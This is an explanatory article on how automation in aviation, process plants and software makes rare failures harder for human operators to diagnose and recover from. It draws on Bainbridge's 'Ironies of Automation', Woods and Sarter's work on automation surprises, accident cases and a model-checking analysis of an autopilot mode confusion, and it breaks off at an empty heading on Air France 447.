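# Complexity, automation and brittleness: why systems that manage complexity for people can make failures harder to recover from

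## What does the argument claim?

Psychologists and engineers have long argued that automation makes breakdowns rarer but leaves the remaining ones harder to understand and repair. Automation is machinery or software that senses, decides or acts in place of a person. For example, autopilots hold aircraft on course, control systems keep chemical plants at the right temperature, and programs spread an online service's traffic across its servers. A person is still responsible for the whole system, such as a pilot, a plant controller or an engineer on call. Researchers call this person the operator, and they have studied since the middle of the twentieth century what happens to operators when machines take over most of their work.

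Satellite navigation can create a small version of this problem. Suppose a courier who has relied on it for years loses the signal in an unfamiliar city. Until then, the device had found a new route within seconds of a missed turning, so the courier hardly noticed such mistakes and never had to learn how the streets connect. Now the courier has to work out where the van is and choose a road, with no recent practice at either. A driver who used a paper map would have got lost more often over the years but would probably get going again sooner. However, that driver might never have accepted a job with thirty addresses a day in a strange city.

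The argument consists of the same five claims whether it is about aircraft, power stations or data centres. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the next.

1. Automation lets a system grow more complex than people could manage by hand.
2. In normal running, automation hides that complexity from the operator.
3. Automation deals with the common faults, so the faults that still reach people are rare and strange.
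4. Operators lose the practice, and the current knowledge of the system's condition, that recovery needs.
5. The failures that remain therefore take longer to diagnose and repair.

One could check the first claim by counting a system's parts, settings and connections before and after its owners automate it. Woods and Sarter (1998) write in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report to NASA on pilots and cockpit computers, that airliner flight decks become complicated without anyone deciding to make them so. Manufacturers add features, options and modes (settings that change how the autopilot behaves) to suit different customers, and pilots have to manage all of them. This fits the claim, but it doesn't show whether automation made the added complexity possible or only coincided with it.

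The usual mechanism behind the second claim is compensation. As a valve slowly clogs, a temperature controller works harder to compensate, so the operator still sees a steady temperature. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the starting point for much of the later work, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way until the trend is beyond control. Woods and Sarter give an example from aviation. When ice or engine trouble makes the lift on the two wings uneven, the autopilot corrects for it without alerting the crew. They may learn of the trouble only when the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct, and then they take over late and unprepared. A human co-pilot would have mentioned how much effort it took to control the aircraft. Whether compensation hides a failure depends on the design, however, and the claim would not hold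 for a system that displayed the controller's effort as well as its result.

The third claim is close to a truism, since designers can automate a response only to faults they have thought of, but it adds that the failures left over are strange as well as rare. A burst tyre is rare, but every driver understands it. *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), a Surfing Complexity blog post on Woods's ideas, points out that operators have no prepared response to a completely novel failure and must improvise one while the system is down. The fourth claim covers two separate losses, one of practice and one of awareness of what the system is doing. An engineer who rehearses emergencies every month keeps the practice but may still have no idea what the system was doing in the ten minutes before it failed, a condition researchers call being out of the loop.

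### Complexity, coupling and brittleness

Complexity here means how many parts a system has and how many ways they can affect one another, including ways nobody planned. A large system can still be simple, like a warehouse with ten thousand identical shelves. A system of only twenty programs can be complex if they all write to one database, and it can surprise the people who wrote it.

Tight coupling, a different property, means that the parts have so little slack or delay between them that trouble in one quickly reaches the next. A stalled engine delays one train on a railway that runs a train every half hour, but it stops the line if trains run every two minutes. Tight coupling therefore takes away the time people need to understand a failure that complexity has already made hard to understand. The courier can pull over, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight. Bainbridge used it as her example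 of a process that a person or machine must stabilise because nobody can simply shut it down.

A brittle system works well inside the conditions its designers planned for and fails abruptly outside them. David Woods, the engineer who wrote the NASA report with Sarter, has done most to develop the idea. His *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016) describes a rapid collapse of performance once events push a system past its boundary. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) gives an example that long predates the theory. Automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely under the flood of calls that follows a disaster, but people who knew the work thought human switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through. Fitts and colleagues doubted that one could generalise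 from this, and the claim about the operators is an informed opinion, not a measurement. The example still illustrates well the difference between a system that stops working entirely at its limit and one that keeps working in part.

Woods (2015) found people using "resilience", the opposite of brittleness, for four different things: rebound after a shock, robustness, the ability to stretch when a surprise arrives, and the ability to go on adapting over the long run. The most important distinction for automation is between robustness and the ability to stretch. In an Increment interview, *Dr. David D. Woods*, Woods explained robustness as the ability to withstand known risks. He uses "resilience", or "graceful extensibility", to mean a system's ability to keep working when it meets a kind of trouble nobody modelled. His example is a hospital emergency department that changes how it works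 after a mass-casualty event.

A backup generator with an automatic switch makes a hospital robust against power cuts, but it does not protect against a fault in the switch. If the staff stop keeping torches because the lights never go out, the generator has made the hospital more robust but less resilient. Much of the argument about automation depends on how often this happens.

Recovery from a failure has five stages: detection, diagnosis, choice of action, repair and restart. Automation can shorten some stages and lengthen others. Bainbridge thought that people could not watch effectively for unlikely events for more than about half an hour, and that automatic alarms therefore had to detect them. A good alarm may thus speed up detection even when hidden workings and out-of-practice operators slow diagnosis and the choice of action.

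### How often, how bad and how long

The argument is mainly about time to recovery, which runs from the onset of a failure to restored service. In discussions of reliability, it is easy to confuse this with how often a system fails or how much damage a failure does, but the three can vary independently. For example, a day-long payroll outage may harm nobody if it ends before payday, while thirty seconds without control of an aircraft near the ground can kill everyone aboard.

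Even there, the fifth claim has a weak reading and a strong one, and an invented example shows the difference. Suppose a factory has 100 faults a year. Ninety are routine and take the operators 5 minutes each, while ten are obscure and take 2 hours each. The factory loses 450 + 1,200 = 1,650 minutes a year, and the average recovery takes 16.5 minutes. Engineers then automate the response to the ninety routine faults so that they take no time. The average recovery for the faults operators still handle is now 120 minutes, about seven times as long as before, although the operators are no worse at fixing faults and the factory loses 450 fewer minutes a year.

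So on the weak reading, where "longer" refers to the average, the fifth claim follows from the third alone and is no cause for alarm. The strong reading is that the *same* obscure fault now takes longer to fix than it would without the automation, because the system has become more complex and less visible (claims 1 and 2) and its operators have lost practice and current knowledge (claim 4). In the factory, if the ten obscure faults went from 120 minutes each to more than 165, the automation would add more time than it saved. Average repair times alone can't show which reading is correct. To find out, we would need to compare repair times for the same failure with and without the automation, or between operators who have and have not been relying on it.

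### The Fitts list and the substitution myth

Many decisions to automate rest on the assumption that a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Critics of this assumption usually trace it to the same 1951 report that described the telephone exchanges. Paul Fitts and nine other psychologists wrote the report for the American board in charge of developing air navigation, and listed in it what people and machines each did better. People appeared to surpass the machines of the day at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. They listed machines as better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly, reasoning deductively, calculating, and doing many things at once.

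Taken literally, the list means automating whatever the machine does better and giving the rest to people. Later writers nicknamed it MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argued that no such division of tasks can work, because the real effects of automation are qualitative. It changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They use "substitution myth", a phrase Sarter and others introduced in 1997, for the belief that automation does not change people's work in this way.

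*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes a hospital that brought in new technology to monitor patients during heart-bypass operations, an example taken from a study of anaesthetic teams by Richard Cook and Woods. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure on the new monitor, staff had to complete a long routine before every operation: plug in the cables, label each channel, zero the sensors, assign the channels to a particular window and call that window up. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, although the machine showed it only when somebody set it up again. The monitor had taken over some work and created other work that no designer had accounted for. The example shows that the new technology changed the rest of the job, but it does not prove that recovery became slower.

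The same problem occurs in software. For *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Courtney Nash (2024) searched more than 10,000 incident reports and analysed 189 incidents that involved automation. In 75% of them, people had to step in to resolve the problem. This is evidence against the idea that automating a service removes people from its repair, but it doesn't show how often automation needs human help in general, because people seldom write reports about faults that software fixes by itself.

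De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a sound first approximation and complain that its critics don't explicitly answer the engineer's question of whether to automate a given function. They also show that Fitts and colleagues foresaw much of the later criticism. In their 1951 report, Fitts and colleagues warned that pilots who rely on the autopilot may lose some of their skill in manual flying. They also urged "great caution" about assuming that people can monitor complex machines and take over when these break down, because a controller cannot decide well in an emergency without having understood the traffic just before it. Fitts himself later called the attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

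Machines have since overtaken people on several of the human entries, at least for some tasks, but Dekker and Woods's objection still stands because it concerns what happens to the work left to people, however tasks are divided. The two sides are closer on this point than their tone suggests, because de Winter and Dodou accept that automation changes people's work in ways designers do not expect. The argument about recovery needs only that as its starting point. Experiments and accident records are still needed to establish how large the effect is.

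### What does not follow

Someone can accept all five claims and still want more automation. Woods and Sarter begin by granting that cockpit automation has brought economic and safety benefits. They firmly reject both "over-automation" and "human error" as diagnoses, and attribute the trouble to poor coordination between crew and machine. They describe the accidents they study as relatively rare, even in very complex systems, partly because skilled operators usually catch the problem in time.

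The five claims apply to automated systems that are complex and tightly coupled, and whose operators must be able to take over. Not every automated system is brittle. Woods holds that all systems have limits, but that they differ in how they behave when events push them to those limits. When an office lift stops between floors, for example, the failure is obvious and does not spread, and people outside the lift can take the stairs.

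Some failures also happen too fast for a person to take over. Bainbridge gave the example of a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, where a fault can develop within seconds and without warning. Even an operator with perfect skills and full knowledge of the plant would be too slow. For such cases she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

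## Why does automation leave people worse placed to take over?

Most processes fail more slowly than a nuclear reactor, and their owners usually expect a person to step in. Bainbridge explained why that person will often be badly prepared. Her paper deals mainly with process industries such as chemicals and steel, with some examples from aviation. It came out four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, to which operators' errors had contributed. Strauch (2018), a former investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, recalls in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* that managers, designers and regulators reacted by calling for operators to be removed from such systems. Bainbridge argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more it may depend on its operator.

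Bainbridge found two ironies, or results directly opposite to what one might expect, in the wish to design people out of systems. One is that designers make mistakes too, and these can be a major source of trouble in a running plant. A mistake in a control program may also survive for years as a latent defect, a fault that goes unnoticed until unusual conditions trigger it. Bainbridge gave no figures for designers' mistakes. She wrote that the people who had collected such figures were reluctant to publish them, because operators may report some kinds of error more readily than others and investigators may disagree about where an error began.

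The other irony is that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In some plants, normal running and shutdown are automatic, while start-up and emergencies are manual. The operator gets those jobs whether or not people are good at them, and perhaps nobody asked what information or help the operator would need.

Once a process is automated, people mostly watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. To take over, they need the manual skill to steady the process and enough knowledge to find the fault, and Bainbridge thought automation weakened both.

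### Out of practice

When experienced operators move a process from one setting to another, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level. Beginners overshoot and then overcorrect, so the output swings around the target. The same thing happens with an unfamiliar shower, where the water takes several seconds to respond to the tap. A guest who finds the water cold turns the tap too far, gets scalded and turns it too far back, while someone who uses the shower every day turns it once and waits.

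Bainbridge thought that people who stop practising lose their feel for how large a correction to make and when. An expert who has spent years watching an automated process may therefore have only a beginner's skill when it fails, and may make it oscillate. Diagnosis also becomes harder. Operators who are in practice know what their corrections should do, so they can infer from an odd response that something is broken. Out-of-practice operators cannot tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged the correction, and they have to spend effort undoing their own mistakes. They take over when the process is already going wrong and needs unusual actions, so they ought to be more skilled and less busy than average.

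Strauch sees this pattern in an accident aboard the cruise ship Crown Princess. The captain and his deputy had given the automatic navigation system the wrong sea state, and the ship began to wander. To silence the alarms, they raised the limit on how sharply the system could steer, and soon afterwards they left the second mate in charge of the bridge. As the turns grew, the mate took the wheel, as mariners are taught to do, but his corrections made each swing larger than the last. The ship heeled over by 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people aboard were injured. The swings closely match Bainbridge's description, but Strauch does not show that the mate had lost his skill at steering. The mate had been in charge for only minutes and did not know the captain's settings, so the accident fits her argument about current knowledge better than the one about practice.

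There was little evidence at the time that skill itself decays. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA report that Bainbridge drew on, Wiener and Curry (1980) knew of no accident that investigators had attributed to lost flying skill, but they had testimony from people who trained pilots. One training manager wrote that good co-pilots became passive after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated Lockheed L-1011, and that the airline had doubled part of their training when they moved to the older Boeing 707. Many crew members regularly switched off the autopilot to maintain their skills. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to the people who have it.

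### Knowledge of the plant and of the last half hour

To deal with an unfamiliar fault, operators have to work out a new strategy from what they know about how the process behaves. Bainbridge argued that this is hard for people who only monitor an automated process, because they are slow to recall knowledge they seldom use, and they gain this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works. Operators who have learned the theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, probably won't understand much of it or remember it when a fault occurs.

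Even an operator who knows the plant thoroughly needs to know its current state. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a process by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its condition. In that time they formed predictions and tentative decisions, for example that a vessel running hot would need attention within the hour. Someone who takes over from an automatic controller in an emergency hasn't had that preparation, so they must either act on very little information or investigate while the fault gets worse.

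Calling for a more experienced colleague may not help, because supervisors who have not kept up their knowledge are in the same position. Strauch illustrates this with an oil pipeline that burst near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010. Alarms went off almost immediately in the control centre, hundreds of miles away in Edmonton. For more than 17 hours the operators believed the cause was a gap in the flow of oil, which can form where a pipeline crosses uneven ground. Such a gap is closed by raising the pressure, so they twice started the pumps, for nearly an hour and a half in total, and pushed more oil out through the break. They called in their supervisors, who agreed with the wrong diagnosis. The company learned that the pipeline had burst only when an employee reported from the site, after more than 800,000 gallons had escaped.

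In this case, detection took moments but diagnosis took most of a day. Nobody can say how long operators would have needed on a less automated pipeline, because they would still have been hundreds of miles from the break, interpreting signals with two possible explanations.

### Checking a machine that does the job better

Bainbridge relied on alarms to catch rare faults because people's attention soon fades, but someone still has to notice when the alarm system itself fails. Operators don't closely watch equipment that has worked well for a long time, and making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

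Bainbridge considered another difficulty more serious. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person, weighs more factors and applies its criteria more exactly, but then asks a person to check that it decides correctly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The person cannot check the decisions as they happen, and can only judge in a general way whether they look acceptable. If the company automated the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is also unclear which decision to accept when the person and the computer disagree.

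The mismatch in speed between people and automated systems is now far greater than it was in a 1983 chemical plant. *Flying by the seat of their pants* (Baxter and Cartlidge, 2013) applies her argument to high-frequency trading, in which programs may hold shares for only a fraction of a second. A person takes 150 to 200 milliseconds to react to a light or a sound. The fastest systems of the time could execute a trade in about 10 microseconds, so they could make 15,000 to 20,000 trades before a person reacted. In August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital switched on new trading software that immediately began to lose money. It took 45 minutes to stop the software, and the firm lost $440 million, or nearly $10 million a minute.

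Human reaction time accounts for almost none of those 45 minutes. A trader can see that the firm is losing $10 million a minute without following individual trades, as long as the screen shows the loss. So Bainbridge's argument is very strong against having people check a computer's decisions one by one, but weaker against having them check the results, which people can often do even if they couldn't have made the decisions themselves. For cases where operators must follow the details, she proposed making the computer decide by methods and at a pace they can follow, even if this is technically less efficient.

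### How a controller hides a growing fault

Results are a poor guide to a system's condition when the controller hides a fault, as the one with the clogging valve did. A made-up numerical example shows how this uses up the time an operator would have had to respond.

A tank holds 1,500 litres of water. Pumps draw off 40 litres a minute, and an automatic valve lets in just enough to keep the tank full. The valve can pass at most 100 litres a minute, so it starts 40% open. Then a seam begins to leak, and the leak grows by 5 litres a minute every hour. An alarm sounds if the level drops to 90% of full.

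| Hours since the leak began | Leak (litres a minute) | Valve opening | Level in the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 100% |
| 4 | 20 | 60% | 100% |
| 8 | 40 | 80% | 100% |
| 12 | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| 13 | 65 | 100% | 90% (alarm) |
| 14 | 70 | 100% | 60% |
| 15 | 75 | 100% | 10% |

An operator who watches the level sees nothing wrong for twelve hours. Then the valve can open no further, and the tank is empty about three hours later. Without the controller, and with the valve fixed at 40%, the level would have started to fall straight away, and the alarm would have sounded after one hour, when the leak was only 5 litres a minute. The operator could then have held the level by opening the valve slightly. With the controller, the alarm sounds when the leak is thirteen times as large and the valve is already fully open.

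The controller gave people twelve hours to mend the seam, but the operator had no reason to look for it. A second alarm, set to sound when the valve passes 50%, would have gone off after two hours. Bainbridge recommended something similar when she wrote that the automatic system should also monitor the variables it controls for unusual movements.

In February 1985, a Boeing 747 nearly crashed after its autopilot masked the effects of an engine problem. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), one of the four engines lost power at 41,000 feet on a flight from Taipei to Los Angeles. The remaining thrust was uneven and pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot held it straight by turning the control wheel to the left, by 6 to 10 degrees at first and eventually by 22.9 degrees. For about three minutes, the wings stayed nearly level and the heading changed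 by only about 4 degrees. Apart from the falling airspeed, only the wheel's position showed that the autopilot was losing control, and the captain did not have his hands on the wheel or include it in his usual scan of the instruments. By the time he disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft had banked past 45 degrees. It fell more than 30,000 feet before he could stabilise it. All 274 people aboard survived, two with serious injuries.

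Strauch, who took part in the investigation, later wrote that the autopilot reached its limit and disconnected itself, but according to the NTSB's report, the captain disconnected it to lower the nose faster. The investigators concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, but they put most of the blame on the captain. His training manual told him to disconnect the autopilot after an engine failure and correct with the rudder, which this autopilot could not move. On two earlier flights, crews had lost power in the same engine and carried on to their destinations. In the last twenty seconds, the instrument that displays the aircraft's bank showed a steep roll while the captain was concentrating on his airspeed. This masking explains why the trouble was so far advanced when it became visible, but not why the captain missed it then.

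An autopilot may also give no sign of its own failure. Wiener and Curry mention a Boeing 707 whose autopilot disengaged so gently over the Atlantic that the aircraft was in a steep spiral before the crew acted, and it lost 30,000 feet. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should "fail obviously". People at the time often counted gradual decline under strain as an advantage of humans over machines, and she warned designers not to copy it. A machine can keep working in part while showing its operator that something is wrong, so her advice need not conflict with Woods's praise for systems that stretch at their limits.

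### The last irony

In a plant where alarms sound all day, the operators get plenty of practice at controlling the process and thinking about it. If the plant runs for a year without trouble, the company has to provide that practice in some other way. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

Wiener and Curry suspected that a moderately reliable machine could be worse than a highly reliable one, because it works well enough for people to trust it but still fails fairly often. Bainbridge was considering how unprepared the operator is when a failure happens, rather than how often failures happen. Neither paper had the data to settle which systems are most dangerous to run.

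Companies have little financial reason to follow Bainbridge's advice. Strauch points out that training costs money without bringing in revenue, so firms rarely provide more than regulators require. The airline whose Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco in 2013 had told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying.

Training is also hard to design for faults that nobody has foreseen. Written procedures cannot cover every fault, so companies rely on operators to handle the rest. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then employ them to provide intelligence. Hollnagel and Dekker extend the point to their whole profession. Human factors engineers use training, procedures, design and automation to make people's work less variable, but few of these remedies would succeed if people did not adapt their work to the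 circumstances.

Bainbridge also reported a worry that the first generation of automated plants, which former manual operators monitored, were "riding on their skills". These operators had learned over many years how the process behaved, and automation took away only their practice. Their successors would never have had that experience. If this is right, an automated system's record will look better in its early years than later, even with the same equipment, and a company that judges automation by its first ten years will be too optimistic.

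A 1994 crash near Columbus, Ohio, shows how automation can hide a weakness that a pilot already had. The captain of a small airliner had failed two flight examinations, both times partly because of trouble with landing approaches on instruments, and had passed each at the second attempt. He then usually let the autopilot fly such approaches. The autopilot did not control speed, and one night in cloud and light snow he let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled. Strauch counts this concealment of an existing weakness as an irony that Bainbridge had not described.

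### How well the argument has held up

Bainbridge reported no experiment of her own in the paper, and her premises are not equally well supported. The evidence for the limit on attention comes from laboratory studies going back to 1950, and the evidence for the difference between expert and novice control comes from research on process operators. She cited nothing for the decay of physical skill, and she described the worry about the next generation only as "some concern". In 1980, Wiener and Curry had listed as open questions how quickly manual skills decay and whether people need time to warm up when they switch from monitoring to controlling. Bainbridge in effect said that people do need time to warm up, but she gave no rate for the decay. Researchers have since tested both skill decay and the need to warm up.

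Some of the studies Bainbridge cited suggest that automation can also help. In one, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because they no longer had to steer while they thought. Automation that keeps working during a failure can thus give the operator time to diagnose it. The mechanisms Bainbridge described apply most clearly when the automation itself fails, or reaches its limit and returns all control to the operator at once.

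In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) examined case studies from three fields that depend on technology. They found that machines had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies remained. They also found new ironies in cloud computing, where processing power is so cheap that developers can bypass their company's procedures and build less dependable systems. Because they relied on published or reported cases, they could not determine how widespread the problems were.

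Strauch's review has the same limitation. He matches accidents to Bainbridge's mechanisms, including several accidents he helped investigate, such as those involving the 747, the cruise ship and the pipeline. These cases are good evidence that the mechanisms occur outside the laboratory. But accident files leave out the flights and shifts on which somebody took over successfully, so they cannot show how often automation leaves people unable to cope, or whether those people would have coped better without it. Strauch notes that accidents in aviation, refining and nuclear power had become less frequent.

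He considers the ironies still unresolved and expects them to remain so as long as systems are imperfect and the public wants a person ready to take over. Accidents in 1984, 2009 and 2013 trouble him particularly. In each, airline pilots relied on an automatic throttle to control their speed during a landing approach and failed to notice that it was no longer holding the speed they had chosen. Such repetition is rare because airlines and regulators around the world read accident reports closely. He attributes the repeated accidents partly to designers who keep adding functions and training that does not cover them all. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration found that pilots in many cases taught themselves to use the automation, unsupervised, on ordinary flights.

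## How does automation surprise the people who run it?

Pilots who teach themselves the automation in service mostly learn how it behaves on ordinary flights. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that their courses covered a few basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. In studies published from 1992 onwards, the two researchers surveyed pilots, collected incidents and watched crews fly simulators, and they kept hearing the same questions: "What is it doing now?", "Why did it do that?", "What will it do next?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Earl Wiener, co-author of the 1980 report on flight decks, had recorded similar questions in 1989.

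In 1997, Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings used the term "automation surprises" for events in which automation does something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. A failure to act can be just as surprising, for example when an aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun to descend.

Operators usually misunderstand the automation well before it surprises them. Suppose a pilot makes a mistake at noon when entering an instruction for a descent that should start at ten past. Until then the flight looks normal, and only an entry on a display differs from what the pilot intended. Woods and Sarter found that crews mostly discovered such errors from the aircraft's behaviour, not from the displays. By then they may have too little time to recover.

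It is hard to establish how often automation surprises the people who run it. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) draws on a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 airliner simulators. Observers saw five deviations from the assigned altitude, which matter because air traffic controllers use altitude to keep aircraft apart. But researchers choose what happens on a simulated mission, so the study doesn't show how often such deviations occur on real flights.

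### Strong, silent and difficult to direct

Pilots described cockpit automation to Woods and Sarter as strong, sometimes silent, and difficult to direct when time is short. It is strong because it can act without a new instruction, for example in response to sensor readings or something a pilot entered an hour earlier. It is silent when it gives little sign of what it is doing or about to do. It is difficult to direct when a pilot knows what the aircraft should do but cannot quickly get the automation to do it.

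A lift is also strong and fairly silent, but it rarely puzzles passengers because they know the few things it can do. But a pilot's mental model, or working idea of how a system behaves, may leave out situations the pilot has never met. Woods and Sarter thought surprises were most likely when such gaps coincide with weak feedback and automation that acts on its own.

All of this happened in a 1994 crash at Nagoya, Japan, one of the cases in *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019). While landing an Airbus A300 by hand, the crew accidentally pressed the switches for a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. The engines gained power and the aircraft rose above its approach path, so the crew pushed the nose down. They then engaged the autopilot, perhaps expecting it to help, but it was still in go-around mode and adjusted the tail to bring the nose up while the crew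 kept pushing it down. When the crew finally tried to climb away, the aircraft stalled and crashed.

Automation that is hard to direct does the most harm in an emergency. Woods and Sarter point out that a crew has more monitoring, communication and decision-making to do when something goes wrong. If reprogramming a route takes a minute, the delay matters little over the ocean but a great deal just before landing.

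### Mode errors

In a mode error, an operator takes an action that would be right in one mode of the automation while the automation is in another. In June 1990, a pilot approaching San Diego in an Airbus A320 wanted to descend at an angle of 3.0 degrees but set a descent of 3,000 feet a minute. At 150 knots, a plausible approach speed, a 3-degree path loses only about 800 feet a minute, so the setting would have made the aircraft descend nearly four times as fast as the pilot intended. The crew caught the mistake after the aircraft had dropped well below the correct path. In January 1992, another A320 crashed near Strasbourg, and the evidence suggests that its crew had selected 3,300 feet a minute instead of 3.3 degrees.

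Those pilots chose the wrong setting themselves, but an autopilot can also change mode without a command, because of its own rules and what its sensors detect. An action that was right a moment ago can then be wrong. Shortly after a Boeing 757 took off from Manchester in 1994, its automation began to level off at a chosen altitude and reduced power. The display guided the pilots to raise the nose, and the aircraft lost speed until they lowered the nose again. Nine days later, a mode change surprised a crew working for the manufacturer. Airbus was operating an A330 at Toulouse when the aircraft changed mode during a simulated engine failure. The new mode had no protection against raising the nose too far, and the aircraft crashed.

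Gawron's list contains 26 accidents and incidents between 1972 and 2013, most of them from a 1996 report by a team at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). At least eleven involved deaths. Going by the short descriptions, about half involved a mode that the crew had not intended, had not noticed or had used wrongly. A later review of the list attributed 58% of the cases to crews losing track of the situation, 36% to difficulty interacting with the automation and 27% to confusion about what it was doing. Some cases were in more than one group.

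The FAA team found incorrect settings in 28% of the reports it studied and improper use of systems in 15%. It found a lack of mode awareness in 6%, but suspected this figure was too low because pilots can hardly report what they didn't notice. According to Insurance Journal (2018), the FAA found in 2013 that more than 60% of a different set of 26 accidents involved pilots' errors after automated systems abruptly changed state.

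Gawron collected cases in which automation seemed to matter, so these figures don't measure the share of all accidents that automation causes. Some of the cases are only loosely about surprise, such as an aircraft that ran off a runway in Chicago because the pilot was slow to use reverse thrust, and another that rolled over in severe icing. The list is better evidence that mode problems recur across manufacturers and decades than of how common they are.

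### The climb that did not stop

In one of the five altitude deviations in the NASA study, an MD-88 crew broke off a landing, levelled off at 2,100 feet and received permission to climb to 5,000. The captain dialled in 5,000 feet, which armed the autopilot's altitude capture, the function that ends a climb at the chosen height. He also set a climb rate of about 2,000 feet a minute.

Passing 4,000 feet, the captain pressed a button to switch to climbing at a constant airspeed. Three seconds later the autopilot began to level off as the aircraft neared its target of 5,000 feet. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to increase the rate of climb to about 4,000 feet a minute. The aircraft went straight through 5,000 feet. "Oops, it didn't arm," he said. He pressed the button that holds the current altitude, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet with a warning sounding.

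The captain's diagnosis was wrong. The capture had armed, but this autopilot disarms it as soon as levelling off begins. Changing the rate of climb after that point also cancels the levelling off, so nothing stops the climb. The only indication was a small window on the instrument panel, which had shown the letters ALT and was now blank.

Rushby describes both the autopilot and the pilot's understanding of it as state machines. A state machine consists of the conditions a system can be in and the rules by which it moves from one to another. The autopilot's state has two parts: its mode (climbing at a set rate, climbing at a set airspeed, levelling off or holding altitude) and whether the capture is armed. In simplified form, it follows four rules:

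- Pressing the capture button arms the capture, or disarms it if it is already armed.
- Setting a rate of climb or an airspeed selects the corresponding climb mode.
- If the capture is armed as the aircraft nears the target, the autopilot starts levelling off and disarms the capture.
- If the autopilot is levelling off when the aircraft reaches the target, it switches to holding altitude.

The pilot's mental model tracks only whether the aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude. Pressing the capture button turns this expectation on or off, and reaching the altitude turns it off. The model has no separate stage for levelling off, which seems sensible because levelling off looks to the pilot like part of the capture. The model matches the autopilot as long as the pilot expects a stop exactly when the capture is armed or the autopilot is levelling off.

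| Event | Autopilot's mode | Capture armed? | Will the aircraft stop at 5,000 feet? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climbing at a set rate | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms the capture | Climbing at a set rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot changes the rate of climb | Climbing at a set rate | No | No | Yes |

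If the captain had turned the wheel a fifth of a second earlier, the aircraft would have climbed faster and still stopped at 5,000 feet. As it was, he had about 15 seconds before it passed that height, and he didn't notice the blank window. He still recovered quickly, because the altitude-hold button works whatever the reason for the climb, so he could end the failure without understanding it.

### Searching for surprises by computer

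Rushby gave both sets of rules to Murφ, a program from Stanford University. Murφ begins in a permitted starting state, applies every rule that applies there, records each new state, and repeats the process from those states until it finds no new ones. In every state it checks whether the autopilot and the mental model match, and if they don't, it prints the events that led there. Engineers call this exhaustive search model checking. Murφ took 0.24 seconds on a 1990s desktop computer to find the sequence in the table.

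Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found the fault by examining a formal description of the autopilot by hand. They proposed keeping the capture armed until the autopilot switched to holding altitude. When Rushby made this change, Murφ found a new mismatch, in which a pilot who pressed altitude hold partway through the climb would disarm the capture without expecting to. Rushby reversed that part of the repair, but Murφ then found that if the pilot pressed the capture button again during levelling off, the aircraft would still level off, although the mental model predicted that it would keep climbing. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button at that stage, and Murφ found no mismatch in any of the seven states that remained reachable.

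Removing the surprises from a system with two variables and a few buttons took several attempts. A real flight deck has far more of both, but engineers already use such programs to search tens of millions of states. Test pilots in a simulator can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking* (Lüttgen and Carreno, 1999) applied the same approach to a flight guidance system for NASA. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) later combined it with simulation to find problems early in design.

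Rushby did not know whether his rules matched the real MD-88, and he chose a plausible mental model without asking pilots what they believed. His method can show that a surprise is possible but not how often it will happen. It also ignores the limits of attention, which matter a great deal in a crowded cockpit. In *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker (2019) distinguishes two ways of explaining surprises. The first is to compare an individual's understanding with what that person should have known, and the second is to examine how people and machines together make sense of events. Rushby's comparison resembles the first, but the loss of Air France flight 447 is hard to explain without the second.

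### Air France 447

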